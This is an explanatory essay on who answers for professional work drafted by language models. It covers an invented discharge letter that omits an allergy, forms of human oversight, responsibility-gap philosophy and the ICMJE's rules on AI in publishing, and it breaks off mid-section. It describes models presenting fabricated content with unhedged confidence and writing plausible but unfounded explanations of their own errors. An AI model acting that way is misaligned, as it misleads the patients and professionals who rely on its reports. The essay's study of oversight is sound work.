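# Who answers for professional work done with AI: human oversight when a model cannot be held responsible

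## What it means to answer for professional work done with a language model

To answer for a piece of professional work is to explain it to someone entitled to judge it, and to bear the consequences if it was bad. Doctors, lawyers, researchers and other professionals now do part of their work with language models. These are AI systems trained on text that write answers to requests, and they underlie chatbots and most AI assistants. A mistake in such work can injure a patient or lose a client's case. The professions have long dealt with people who make such mistakes through licensing, disciplinary hearings, lawsuits and insurance. These methods don't work on a model, which has no licence to lose and no money to pay. Someone else has to answer for the work, and there is no agreement on who that should be.

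### A discharge letter

In an invented case, a woman spends five days in hospital with pneumonia. On the second day she comes out in hives after a dose of amoxicillin, a penicillin, and a nurse records the reaction. When she goes home, a language model built into the hospital's record system drafts her discharge letter, from which her family doctor will learn what happened and what to do next. The draft is clear and well organised, but it omits the reaction. A junior doctor with eleven letters to finish reads it, finds nothing wrong and signs it. Six weeks later the family doctor, seeing no allergy in the letter, prescribes amoxicillin for a chest infection, and the woman ends up in intensive care with anaphylactic shock.

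A Dutch academic hospital already routinely gives its doctors discharge letters drafted by a language model and requires them to review and edit the text. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 letters by the hospital's physicians with versions that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote from the same patients' records. Clinicians who did not know which was which scored the two about equally for correctness, but rated the model's versions less complete (a median of 4.5 out of 5, against 5).

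Physicians also leave information out of discharge letters. *A systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* on the risks of these letters cites an evaluation of more than 2,000, about 60% of which lacked essential information. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a blinded comparison in which doctors approved 92% of the AI drafts with only minor changes, against 70% of the letters written by clinicians. The invented case matters here because it isn't obvious who answers for an omission when a model drafts the letter. It is not evidence that models write worse letters than people do.

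The family doctor could also be the one who answers. A coroner's report from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2021) describes a patient's death in a case that did not involve AI. The hospital had correctly highlighted her reaction to a penicillin on the discharge summary, and her family practice had entered it in her notes. Seven weeks after entering it, the practice prescribed amoxicillin by telephone, and she died of an allergic reaction.

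### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Three ideas run together when people ask who is responsible for the letter.

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning someone entitled to judge the actor's conduct. The actor must explain and justify that conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, supplying information is not enough to count as being held to account unless consequences are possible, so a hospital that publishes its error statistics is transparent but has not yet been held to account. The junior doctor's forums include her employer, the medical regulator and perhaps a court. Other people may be accountable too. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues,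 2022) points out that a society can designate people as accountable who did not directly cause the harm, because of their rank, their ability to explain what happened or their ability to pay. For example, a hospital's chief executive might owe an explanation for a letter she never saw.

Moral responsibility, by contrast, means being a fitting target of blame or praise for what one did. Causing harm is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a young child, who can cause an outcome without being open to blame. Philosophers usually also require control and knowledge. The junior doctor had control, since she could have opened the patient's chart, but she did not know about the hives. Ignorance normally excuses, but most philosophers think it does not if the ignorance is itself blameworthy. Signing without opening the chart looks like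 a "benighting act", the term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) takes from Holly Smith for the earlier lapse that produces such ignorance.

Philosophers disagree about when a person is to blame for acting in ignorance. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that she is to blame for an act that left her ignorant only if she was aware at the time that she was doing wrong. On this view, a doctor who has read two hundred good drafts and no longer thinks about the chart might escape blame altogether. Opponents reply that a babysitter who forgets an infant's dietary restrictions and serves food to which the child is allergic still seems blameworthy, even though the danger was not on her mind. If Zimmerman is right, and the managers and engineers behind the tool also acted in honest ignorance, nobody is fairly to blame for the harm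 to the patient. This is usually called a responsibility gap.

Liability is the legal obligation to compensate for harm or accept a penalty. People often confuse it with responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, but the two can fall on different parties. A hospital may have to pay for an employee's negligence even though its directors did nothing blameworthy, and a blameworthy doctor may pay nothing because her employer or insurer pays instead.

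After a death in Wolverhampton in December 2024, again without AI, fault and the duty to explain fell on different parties. The coroner's report, *Margaret McNaughton* (Lees, 2025), recounts that the patient's admission records listed no known drug allergies and that she had reportedly told paramedics the same. A second hospital system had shown a penicillin allergy since May 2023. A doctor who had not seen or spoken to her prescribed a penicillin-based antibiotic. Within 25 minutes of the dose she had a cardiac arrest, and she died eleven days later. The coroner called the missing check a "Gross Failure" by the prescriber. She nevertheless sent her report to the hospital trust, which had 56 days to respond, because its policies made prescribers responsible for recording allergies but did not cover how to check them. The prescriber, a temporary doctor, had left, and the coroner had no statement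 from them. The inquest did not address compensation, since coroners in England do not decide civil liability.

### What a signature does

Doctors have long signed letters that a trainee drafted or a secretary typed. The signature means that a licensed person has adopted the text as her own, whoever produced it. She then faces several kinds of pressure.

By law, only people with a licence may perform certain acts, such as prescribing, and a regulator can restrict or withdraw the licence of someone who performs them badly. The signer also owes the patient a duty of care. If the patient sues, a court will compare the signer's conduct with the standard of care, the level of skill and caution the law expects of a competent professional. Official guidance can inform that standard. For example, Community Pharmacy England's *National Patient Safety Alert* on wrongly recorded penicillin allergies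 tells hospitals to include checking allergy status at discharge in their training. Discipline is often milder than being struck off. Under the Wolverhampton trust's policy, a supervisor counsels a doctor who makes a prescribing error and asks for reflection, and the doctor is suspended from prescribing only if patients would otherwise be at risk. Professional insurance covers a named practitioner or her employer, so an injured patient can claim against someone able to pay.

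Having to answer for a letter affects its accuracy only indirectly, because the signer expects that she may have to explain herself. When a model writes the draft, she can explain less. The junior doctor can tell an inquiry why she accepted the text, but not why the reaction was missing from it. Her hospital may not be able to explain much more. In the Dutch study, the software vendor chose the model and kept the exact wording of its instructions secret, and the researchers could not substitute another model.

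### How a language model writes, and errs

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. In pretraining, the first of two training stages, the developer adjusts the model until its output matches the statistical patterns of an enormous body of text. Models learn grammar, spelling and the tone of a medical letter very well because these follow patterns that recur constantly, but an isolated fact, such as a stranger's birthday, follows no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid, less two corrections. One correction is small when wrong answers greatly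 outnumber right ones, and the other is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The second stage, post-training, should teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests of models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

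The result is fabrication, often called hallucination, in which a model presents invented content as fact. The model produces true and false sentences by the same procedure, so both sound equally confident. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five freely downloadable models on factual questions, half of them deliberately vague, and found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers.

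Fabricated details have reached medical records. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription of her appointment and later found a fabricated claim of drug use in a medical letter. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found similar tools mistranscribing drugs and diagnoses.

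When a model drafts a discharge letter, unlike when it answers a quiz about birthdays, it receives the facts in the patient's record. The more common failure then seems to be omission. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' charts, and where they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. One invention was serious, because the summary described a patient's moderate narrowing of a heart valve as severe. An audit of 50 emergency-department drafts in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions and one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Most of those omissions were probably minor, since physicians writing by hand left out the same items in 21 of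 36 notes.

A reader can see an invented splint in the draft and doubt it, but a missing allergy leaves nothing to doubt. The next prescriber then "has no signal at the point of decision", as *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan* puts it. Only verification would have helped the junior doctor, meaning a check of the draft against something other than the model's own output, in this case the chart.

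### Forms of oversight

Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person can check, correct or stop what an AI system produces. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that ordinary chatbots leave much of this job to the user, with providers disclosing that the system can make mistakes and recommending that users check important information. Institutions have more elaborate options, which protect the woman in the invented case to very different degrees.

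The hospital in that case has chosen to have a doctor approve every letter before it is sent. In principle this protects every patient, but it takes a doctor's time on every letter, and the review can easily become a formality. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, distinguishes substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence behind an output, from "ceremonial" review, which is formal sign-off. The junior doctor read the whole letter, but her review was still close to ceremonial because she had nothing at hand to compare the letter with.

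Checking a sample of letters takes less time. The Dutch hospital discharged 1,065 patients in the week of the study. Suppose, for illustration, that one letter in 200 left out an allergy, or about five a week. A senior doctor who compared a random 5% of letters with the charts would read about 53 a week and find a faulty one roughly once a month. In that time, about twenty other faulty letters would have gone out. Sampling helps estimate the error rate but does little for any particular patient.

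Another arrangement sends a person only the flagged cases. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives the example of drug side-effect reports, where the AI processes most non-serious reports alone and passes those it cannot handle to a person, such as ones with coding discrepancies or doubts about what caused the event. This concentrates expert attention where it seems most useful, provided the errors are flagged. An allergy left out of a letter is not flagged unless a separate program compares each letter with the patient's allergy list.

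The last form is monitoring results afterwards, through logs, audits and incident reports. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that review of aggregate performance "scales and sees individual harm late". With this form of oversight, the hospital would learn from incidents like that of the woman in intensive care only after they had happened.

Much of the literature sorts these arrangements into humans "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop", but uses the labels inconsistently, so plain descriptions are safer. "On the loop" covers flagged cases in *AI and Human Oversight*, supervision of aggregate behaviour in *LAAF*, and periodic review of old chat records in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026).

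The overseer's powers also matter. In an example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist can correct a single report that an AI tool generated, while a clinical lead can suspend the tool. Like the radiologist, the junior doctor can correct the letter in front of her, but if the drafting tool regularly leaves out allergies, someone more senior has to find out and switch it off.

### Four positions and three questions

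The most familiar view is that the professional who signs must check the model's work and answer for it as if she had written it herself. Others would limit models to uses where an undetected error does little harm and can be undone, and would attach a disclaimer so that no professional has to answer for the output. Some place responsibility mainly on the company that builds or sells the tool (the developer) and the hospital, firm or journal that uses it (the deployer). Still others would let the AI act without a professional's check wherever an insured operator will pay for any harm.

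In the case of the discharge letter, one of these views points to the junior doctor, and another to a rule that would have prevented the model from being used for such letters. A third points to the hospital and its software vendor, and a fourth to an operator that sends the letter without a doctor's signature.

The disagreement is partly about values, since someone may want a human being to answer to the patient even if that person's checking improves nothing. But much of it depends on facts, such as whether professionals catch a model's errors. The case for holding the signing professional responsible relies heavily on their catching them. If they mostly don't, the signature provides someone to blame but does little to protect the patient. Another question is whether staff follow task limits and disclaimers in practice, because a tool meant for harmless paperwork does not stay low-stakes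 if busy staff start using it for prescriptions. It also matters whom courts, juries and regulators blame after harm occurs. A hospital can promise to stand behind its staff, and an operator can buy insurance, but neither arrangement does what its supporters want if the junior doctor still gets the blame.

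## The argument that a model cannot be accountable, so the professional must check its work

People who want the signing professional to check a model's work usually argue that a person must be accountable because a machine can't be. This argument leaves out several steps, some of them much weaker than others.

1. To be accountable for a piece of work, one must be able to explain and justify it, face consequences if it is bad, and make amends to anyone it harms.
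2. A language model can do none of these things in the sense that matters.
3. Someone must be accountable for professional work.
4. So the person who signs the work is accountable for it.
5. Nobody can fairly answer for a claim without grounds for believing it.
6. So the person who signs must verify what the model wrote.

### What accountability requires

The argument's first step mostly follows Bovens. Some scholars dispute his requirement that the actor may face consequences, and think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman, for example, can get people redress but often has no power to punish anyone. Consequences can also be informal, and he cites Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism, whose career and public image were ruined by bad publicity.

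Making amends is not part of Bovens's definition, although he counts civil remedies among the possible consequences. The legal philosopher John Gardner, whose work Kiener takes up in *AI and Responsibility*, offers better support for it. Gardner held that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today but didn't should take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise. Likewise, a doctor who left an allergy out of a letter still owes the patient a corrected letter and an apology.

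### Why a model falls short

A model will readily produce an explanation that looks much like answering for its work. If the hospital in the invented case asks why the discharge letter left out the hives, the model may write that it gave priority to the pneumonia, apologise, and promise to include allergies in future.

For Kiener, answering for one's conduct means giving the reasons that seemed to justify it, rather than reporting what happened and what caused it, as a detached eyewitness would. The model's explanation of the omission is unreliable even as an eyewitness report, because the model writes it as it wrote the letter, one probable token after another. Nothing in that procedure guarantees that the explanation describes what actually led to the omission. It may be right, but someone would have to verify it, just like the letter.

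The text also falls short as a justification, but for a different reason. When the junior doctor says she believed the draft was complete, others can hold that against her later, and if she promises to open the chart next time, her supervisor can check whether she does. The model's promise commits nobody to anything, and unless someone changes the model or its instructions, it will draft the next letter as if the exchange had never happened.

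Better tools for tracing how a model computes its output would help explain what caused that output. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think technical explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for holding people responsible. A complex system may be understandable only after the event, and only to a few specialists with plenty of time, which does not help a doctor foresee an error. And a person who knowingly uses an unpredictable system can be to blame for the result without understanding how the system works.

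The fullest argument about consequences comes from a paper on weapons, *Killer robots* (Sparrow, 2007). Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who should be put on trial, with the machine itself as one candidate. He grants that we could lock up a robot, damage it, destroy it, or dock any wages it earned, but he denies that this would be punishment unless the robot suffered. Its suffering would also have to matter enough to us that we would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. A robot that met these conditions would be a moral person whose death we should mourn, so sending it to war in place of a human would no longer avoid such deaths.

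This depends on what punishment is for. Sparrow concedes in a note that punishment may not require suffering if its aim is to educate and rehabilitate offenders, and on that theory retraining a model might count as punishment. Retraining might also be a consequence in Bovens's looser sense. But accountability, as Bovens describes it, works partly by anticipation, and there is no good reason to think that a drafting tool writes a more careful letter today because engineers may retrain it next month.

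Amends look easier to arrange. A model has no money, but that is because of the law, and a legislature could change it.

### The comparison with corporations

Corporations have no bodies or feelings, yet courts fine them, regulators question them and the public demands apologies from them. Bovens explicitly allows the accountable actor to be an organisation. If a company can be accountable without being human, perhaps an AI system can be too.

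According to Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Christian List thinks it may be plausible to treat some AI systems like group agents, such as companies, and to attribute a form of moral and legal responsibility to them. The legal counterpart is "electronic personhood", which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace to sources including a 2017 European Parliament resolution on robotics. An AI system with legal personality could own assets or carry insurance, and an injured patient could sue it.

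The comparison shows that accountability doesn't require a body, and it makes the model's inability to pay look temporary. It is less clear that giving the model its own money would help the patient. Suppose the law required the drafting model to have a fund of €1 million. The woman in intensive care could claim from it, but the money would have come from the hospital or the software vendor. If her care cost more than the fund held, the model's separate legal personality could shield both from paying the rest, so she might have done better to sue them directly.

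Corporations also respond to penalties through people. Directors who fear for their bonuses or reputations can order changes, and one of them can answer questions at an inquest. A model with a bank account has no such person unless the law appoints one, and then that person would be accountable. A defender of List could reply that an AI system might one day manage its own fund and take care not to lose it. That would be a serious reply, although such a system would have little in common with a tool that drafts letters.

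Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object that bureaucracies and companies are an odd model for a solution, because they already produce harms for which no individual is culpable. They warn against "legal solutionism", meaning settling who pays while neglecting who was responsible and how to prevent the next case. Liability rules require proof of causation and of serious harm, so they don't cover risky conduct that happens to hurt nobody, and a rich company may just pay the damages. In the hospital, a compensation fund would do nothing about the missing allergies until one of them had injured someone who could prove it.

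### Why the signer, and not someone else

Even if a model cannot be accountable, someone must be, partly out of respect for the people affected. Sparrow thinks we owe even an enemy soldier enough respect that somebody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill him, and that his relatives are entitled to know who it was and why. A hospital surely owes its patients at least as much. Accountability also has a practical purpose because, according to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the more people can legitimately escape blame, the weaker their incentive to prevent harm.

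Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, warned that computers were eroding accountability and identified four barriers to it. So many people contribute to a system that none of them seems to be at fault, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Developers come to regard bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for them. The list also fits language models well, with fabrications and omissions in place of bugs.

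If the model cannot answer for the letter, someone else must, but that does not make the signer accountable. The responsible party could as easily be the vendor that built the tool or the hospital that installed it. A signature is an attractive remedy for the problem of many hands because it puts one doctor's name on the letter, whatever the vendor, the hospital's IT department and the ward staff contributed. But making the signer alone answer for it leaves Nissenbaum's last barrier in place, since the vendor still owns the product and bears no liability for it.

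There is some reason to hold the signer in particular responsible. The junior doctor has a licence, was the last to see the letter, and could have stopped it. The traditional rule also partly supports choosing her. As *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes it, the manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, and an operator who uses it within that specification accepts responsibility for what happens. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is solely to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not meant to explode.

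A language model comes with no comparable specification, so it is hard to say whether a missing allergy is more like the burning or the explosion. The vendor will probably point out that it warned users about mistakes. Sparrow accepts this kind of defence from arms manufacturers. If they have made it clear that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to those who send it into battle regardless. But the hospital's managers decided to use the tool, not the junior doctor, so by this reasoning the vendor's warning shifts responsibility to them at least as much as to her.

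Perhaps there is no need to choose one responsible party. Kiener argues that holding one person more responsible does not have to make others less responsible. In one example, Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when its sensors detect a clear road, and Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The sensors misread a gap in the fog as a clear road, and the car accelerates and skids. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must both answer to the victims, as must the testers, designers and regulators who contributed.

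Kiener can spread answerability this widely because he does not tie it to fault. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling for him to shrug and drive on. The parents can demand an account from him, even if all he can honestly say is that he took every care and it wasn't enough. If Kiener is right, the junior doctor owes the patient an account of her part, and so do the vendor and the hospital. This does not settle which of them should lose a licence or pay damages. In practice, the patient may also hear from many answerable people and still get no satisfactory explanation. The opposite danger, which critics call the "moral crumple zone", is that the person nearest to the accident takes the blame for a system she barely controlled.

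### The responsibility gap

Suppose the signer is at least one of the people who must answer for the letter. According to the fifth step, she cannot fairly do so without grounds for believing its contents. The usual conclusion is that she must check the letter to get those grounds. But someone could accept the same step and conclude that it is unfair to hold her responsible when she cannot get them.

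Matthias draws the second conclusion and extends it to everyone else involved with a machine that learns. Like most philosophers, he thinks responsibility requires knowledge and control. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect the program line by line, so the programmer is responsible for its errors. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only infer from tests what it will do. They have even less control if the machine keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive for half an hour, causing him to miss a meeting and a lot of money to be lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own program to the traffic in the building. Such cases make up what Matthias calls the responsibility gap. He thinks giving up the machines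 is unrealistic.

Only part of this applies to the discharge letter. A model in a hospital's record system does not usually go on learning from each letter it drafts, so the hospital can test a fixed version before using it. The model's numbers are still unreadable, however, and tests can show how often it leaves out an allergy but not which patient will be next. Even so, this statistical knowledge seems to bear on responsibility, though Matthias dismisses it because it does not guarantee against error. People can reasonably blame a manager for installing a tool without any safeguard when she knows that it drops the allergy from one letter in 200.

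Sparrow finds a similar gap in war. Blaming the programmers of a truly autonomous weapon would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Blaming the commanding officer would mean punishing him for a choice he did not control. Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to act against orders but too immature to bear responsibility. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to their victims or to the officer. The same argument, applied to the junior doctor, is a strong objection to relying on her signature. Yet Sparrow allows that an officer who orders long-range artillery fire remains responsible for shells that land off target, because he accepted that risk. A drafting tool with a known error rate seems closer to artillery than to a child soldier, so whoever decided to use it has little excuse for its errors.

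Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias and Sparrow treat four different responsibility gaps as one problem. A gap in culpability arises when everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A gap in moral accountability arises when, for example, a doctor who used an AI system cannot explain a diagnosis to her patient. A gap in public accountability arises when citizens cannot find out why a public agency reached a decision, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software and will not disclose how it works. The fourth gap is in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. Engineers, managers and users may not recognise this duty as theirs, or may lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it.

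A hospital can close one of these gaps without closing the others. If it disciplines the junior doctor, somebody has taken the blame, but the patient still doesn't know why the letter omitted her reaction, and nobody has the job of finding out whether the tool regularly makes this kind of omission.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour "meaningful human control", a standard for the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines. The arrangement should respond to the values and intentions of the relevant people. It should also be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who designed, developed or used it. That person should know enough about the system's abilities and limits, be aware that she is the one who will answer for it, and be able to fulfil that role. A newly qualified doctor who hasn't been told about omissions in the drafts doesn't know enough to meet this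 standard. The hospital would have to train her properly or find someone better placed.

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process and that technology has created no special gap in it. As Danaher summarises the reasoning, if we can trace responsibility for what a machine did to some human, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, it would not be fitting to blame anyone, and the demand for a culprit was illegitimate. This may be right about blame, but the woman in intensive care could agree that nobody deserves blame and still want an explanation, payment for her treatment and some assurance that it won't happen to anyone else.

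Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also discuss, accept that there will be responsibility gaps but are not troubled by them. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and society tolerates this if engineers have kept the risk as low as is technically feasible. The reply is that standards of reasonable care are well established for bridges, but people still disagree about how to set them for AI.

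In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) question whether opacity and weak control are unique to machines, since cognitive science finds that people often have little insight into their own minds and limited control over them. The junior doctor might have forgotten the hives while writing the letter herself, and been no better able to explain the lapse. Her profession would still have held her to account, and if that was fair, a model's opacity cannot by itself excuse her.

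### Whether the signer can check

A duty to verify makes sense only if verification is possible. Matthias dismissed such a duty in a footnote, using the example of a system that identifies lung cancer cells in microscope images, for use in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. He calls having an expert confirm each diagnosis the "trivial solution", but writes that the system exists because there is no expert, and that nobody would need it if there were one. Elsewhere he describes machines that work too fast for a person to supervise, such as the controller of 16 lifts in a 90-floor building.

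The footnote overstates the difficulty, because checking an answer is often much quicker than producing one. A discharge letter might take 20 minutes to write by hand and three minutes to read. If the doctor also spends four minutes comparing the draft with the allergy list and the drug chart, she still saves 13 minutes. If she instead has to spend 15 minutes going through the full record of a five-day stay to be sure nothing important is missing, she saves only two minutes, and she may skip that check when she has eleven letters to finish.

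The duty to verify is therefore easiest to defend where the professional has something specific to look up. A lawyer with a legal database can quickly find out whether a cited case exists, but an omission is harder to find because nothing on the page points to it. Experiments can test whether professionals catch errors when they have the chance. Where checking is impossible, though, a duty to verify amounts to a duty not to sign off on the work, and the lung cancer system would go unused in the places that needed it.

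Checking can also be circular. Sparrow notes that a person may make the final decision on every attack and still depend on AI for the information behind it, as when a fighter pilot acts on icons that software has labelled friend or foe. A doctor who checks a draft letter against a summary of the chart is in a similar position if a model wrote both.

A professional can also have grounds for a statement without checking it herself. Doctors act on blood results without repeating the test because they rely on the laboratory's record of accuracy and on somebody there answering for its results. How much a junior doctor has to verify in an AI draft depends partly on who else answers for the drafting tool. If the tool had a measured error rate, and a vendor or hospital that answered for its errors, she might reasonably sign after a lighter check.

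## Rules for authors, reviewers and editors in scholarly publishing

The people listed as authors on a research paper answer for it, so journals soon had to decide whether a language model could be listed. They decided that it could not, for much the same reasons that others want a professional's signature. The best-known rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow.

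### What an author agrees to

The ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria that every author must meet. An author must have contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data. She must also have drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Being accountable means ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part of the work are "appropriately investigated and ...".

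Authors can be accountable in this sense without guaranteeing that the paper is right. Suppose a reader writes two years after a drug trial is published to say that the patient numbers in two of its tables don't match. An author who made an honest mistake has not broken her agreement, but she would if she ignored the letter. She should also be able to say which co-author handled the data, so that the question reaches the right person. The corresponding author should stay available after publication to respond to critiques and requests for data.

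A model can arguably meet the first two criteria, because it can analyse data and draft papers. If asked, it will also write that it approves the final version and agrees to be accountable. But by the time the reader's letter arrives, the developer may have withdrawn the model, and its replacement will have no record of the trial. The ICMJE says chatbots should not be listed as authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

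The first criterion can also exclude people. Raising money, supervising the group in a general way or helping with the writing does not make someone an author, and the ICMJE wants such contributors listed in the acknowledgements instead. If a researcher has a model choose the question, design the analysis and interpret the results, and then tidies up the prose herself, she seems to fail the first criterion. The model fails the fourth, so the paper has no author. This worry would have been far-fetched when the ICMJE first wrote about chatbots, but it no longer is.

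### The dispute of early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks a few papers and preprints named it as an author, including one on its performance in the American medical licensing exam. In January 2023 *Nature* announced that it would accept no language model as an author and that researchers who used one had to report it in the paper. *Science* also refused to accept a model as an author, and at first it banned all text written by such tools. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, published its own statement on 13 February, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) updated its recommendations in May, according to a comparison of journal policies by balospe.

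Editors settled within a few months whether a model could be an author. They have disagreed much more about how far authors may use a model and what they must declare. The publisher Springer Nature, for example, later exempted "AI-assisted copy editing" from its disclosure rule.

### The ICMJE's rules of January 2026

In January 2026 the ICMJE (2026) added a Section V on AI to its recommendations and revised its guidance on scientific misconduct. The annotated copy marks the whole section as new, and most of the other AI changes are cross-references to it. The recommendations already banned chatbot authors. The new section combines that ban with duties for reviewers and editors, who had received less attention.

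The ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells authors not to list AI as an author or cite it as one. A companion page, *Use of AI by Authors*, adds that AI-generated material is not acceptable as a primary source. A reader who follows up a citation should find somebody's evidence, but if a paper cites a chatbot for the frequency of penicillin allergy, the reader finds only what a model wrote on one occasion. The European Association of Science Editors' *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) notes that such output may not be reproducible, and suggests that editors consider whether authors should save and time-stamp any output they discuss.

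Under Section V, humans are "ultimately responsible" for reviewing AI-assisted content and ensuring that it is accurate. This goes further than the fourth authorship criterion, under which authors agree to be accountable and must deal with questions when they come up. They must now also look for errors before anyone asks.

The clause on attribution may be the hardest to obey. It makes humans responsible for citing the right sources, getting permissions and making sure nothing in the paper is plagiarised, since AI tools may use other people's work without credit. An author usually knows where she found an idea she borrowed herself, but if she accepts a model's paragraph, she may have to search for a source she has never read, without knowing whether one exists. Software can find copied wording but is much less help in finding borrowed arguments.

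Disclosure has to cover which tool someone used and for what purpose. Authors describe the use in both the cover letter and the paper, with writing help in the acknowledgements and help with data collection, analysis or figures in the methods. This division is sensible because another researcher repeating the study needs to know if a model sorted the patients into groups, but has little use for knowing that it corrected the punctuation. Failing to disclose may require corrective action and can count as misconduct in some circumstances.

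Editors have to ask authors about AI use and, according to the ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, should be alert to authors who don't disclose it. The same page describes spell-checking and grammar correction as generally acceptable, but says that editors must consider content generation in the context of the work. It also makes editors responsible for the accuracy of any podcasts, educational questions or patient summaries that their journal produces with AI. A patient who reads a wrong dose in such a summary has a complaint against the journal, even if the dose in the paper was correct.

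### Reviewers and confidential manuscripts

Peer reviewers advise an editor on whether to publish a paper, usually without the authors learning who they are, so a careless reviewer answers to almost no one but the editor. The rules on AI in reviewing mostly concern confidentiality, because a manuscript under review is a private communication and may contain unpublished results. Under Section V, nobody at the journal should upload a manuscript to an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality unless the authors have explicitly agreed. The ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* also requires reviewers to follow the journal's AI policy or ask permission first, disclose any use of AI, and make sure its output is valid.

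Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, is stricter about what reviewers may share. In *Using AI in peer review with confidence*, it tells reviewers to use a private tool, one that does not retain, share or learn from what they enter, and even then not to enter any text, data, figures or findings from the manuscript. A reviewer could ask such a tool which statistical tests suit small samples, but not whether the manuscript used the right one. According to Academic Jobs' summary of the policy, reviewers may get help with language or background literature, but must name the tool and its purpose unless they used it only for basic grammar and spelling checks. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, prohibited generative AI in its peer review process in a 2023 notice, cited in *Responsible use of AI in peer review* (Škrinjar and Međaković, 2026).

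These rules protect authors' confidentiality but somewhat reduce the quality of reviews. A model given the whole manuscript might detect that the numbers in two tables don't match, but Elsevier's rule forbids this use. A publisher can avoid the conflict by running the model itself, as Frontiers does with an in-house platform for its reviewers.

Many reviewers seem to have started using AI without waiting for permission. Briefly's *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review* describes a survey of about 1,600 academics in 111 countries, more than half of whom had used AI while reviewing. Nearly a quarter had increased their use over the past year. The figures don't distinguish reviewers who polished two sentences from those who pasted in the manuscript and copied the AI's verdict, so they can't show how often reviewers broke important rules.

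### Disclosure, invented references and penalties

Few authors declare that they used AI. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports on two research letters in which between 3.3% and 5.7% of authors declared AI use in manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network and BMJ Group journals. In the JAMA Network journals, the most common declared use was correcting or refining language (68%). The true rate of use is probably much higher. More than half of the academics in the peer-review survey had used AI on other people's papers, and it would be surprising if they almost never used it on their own.

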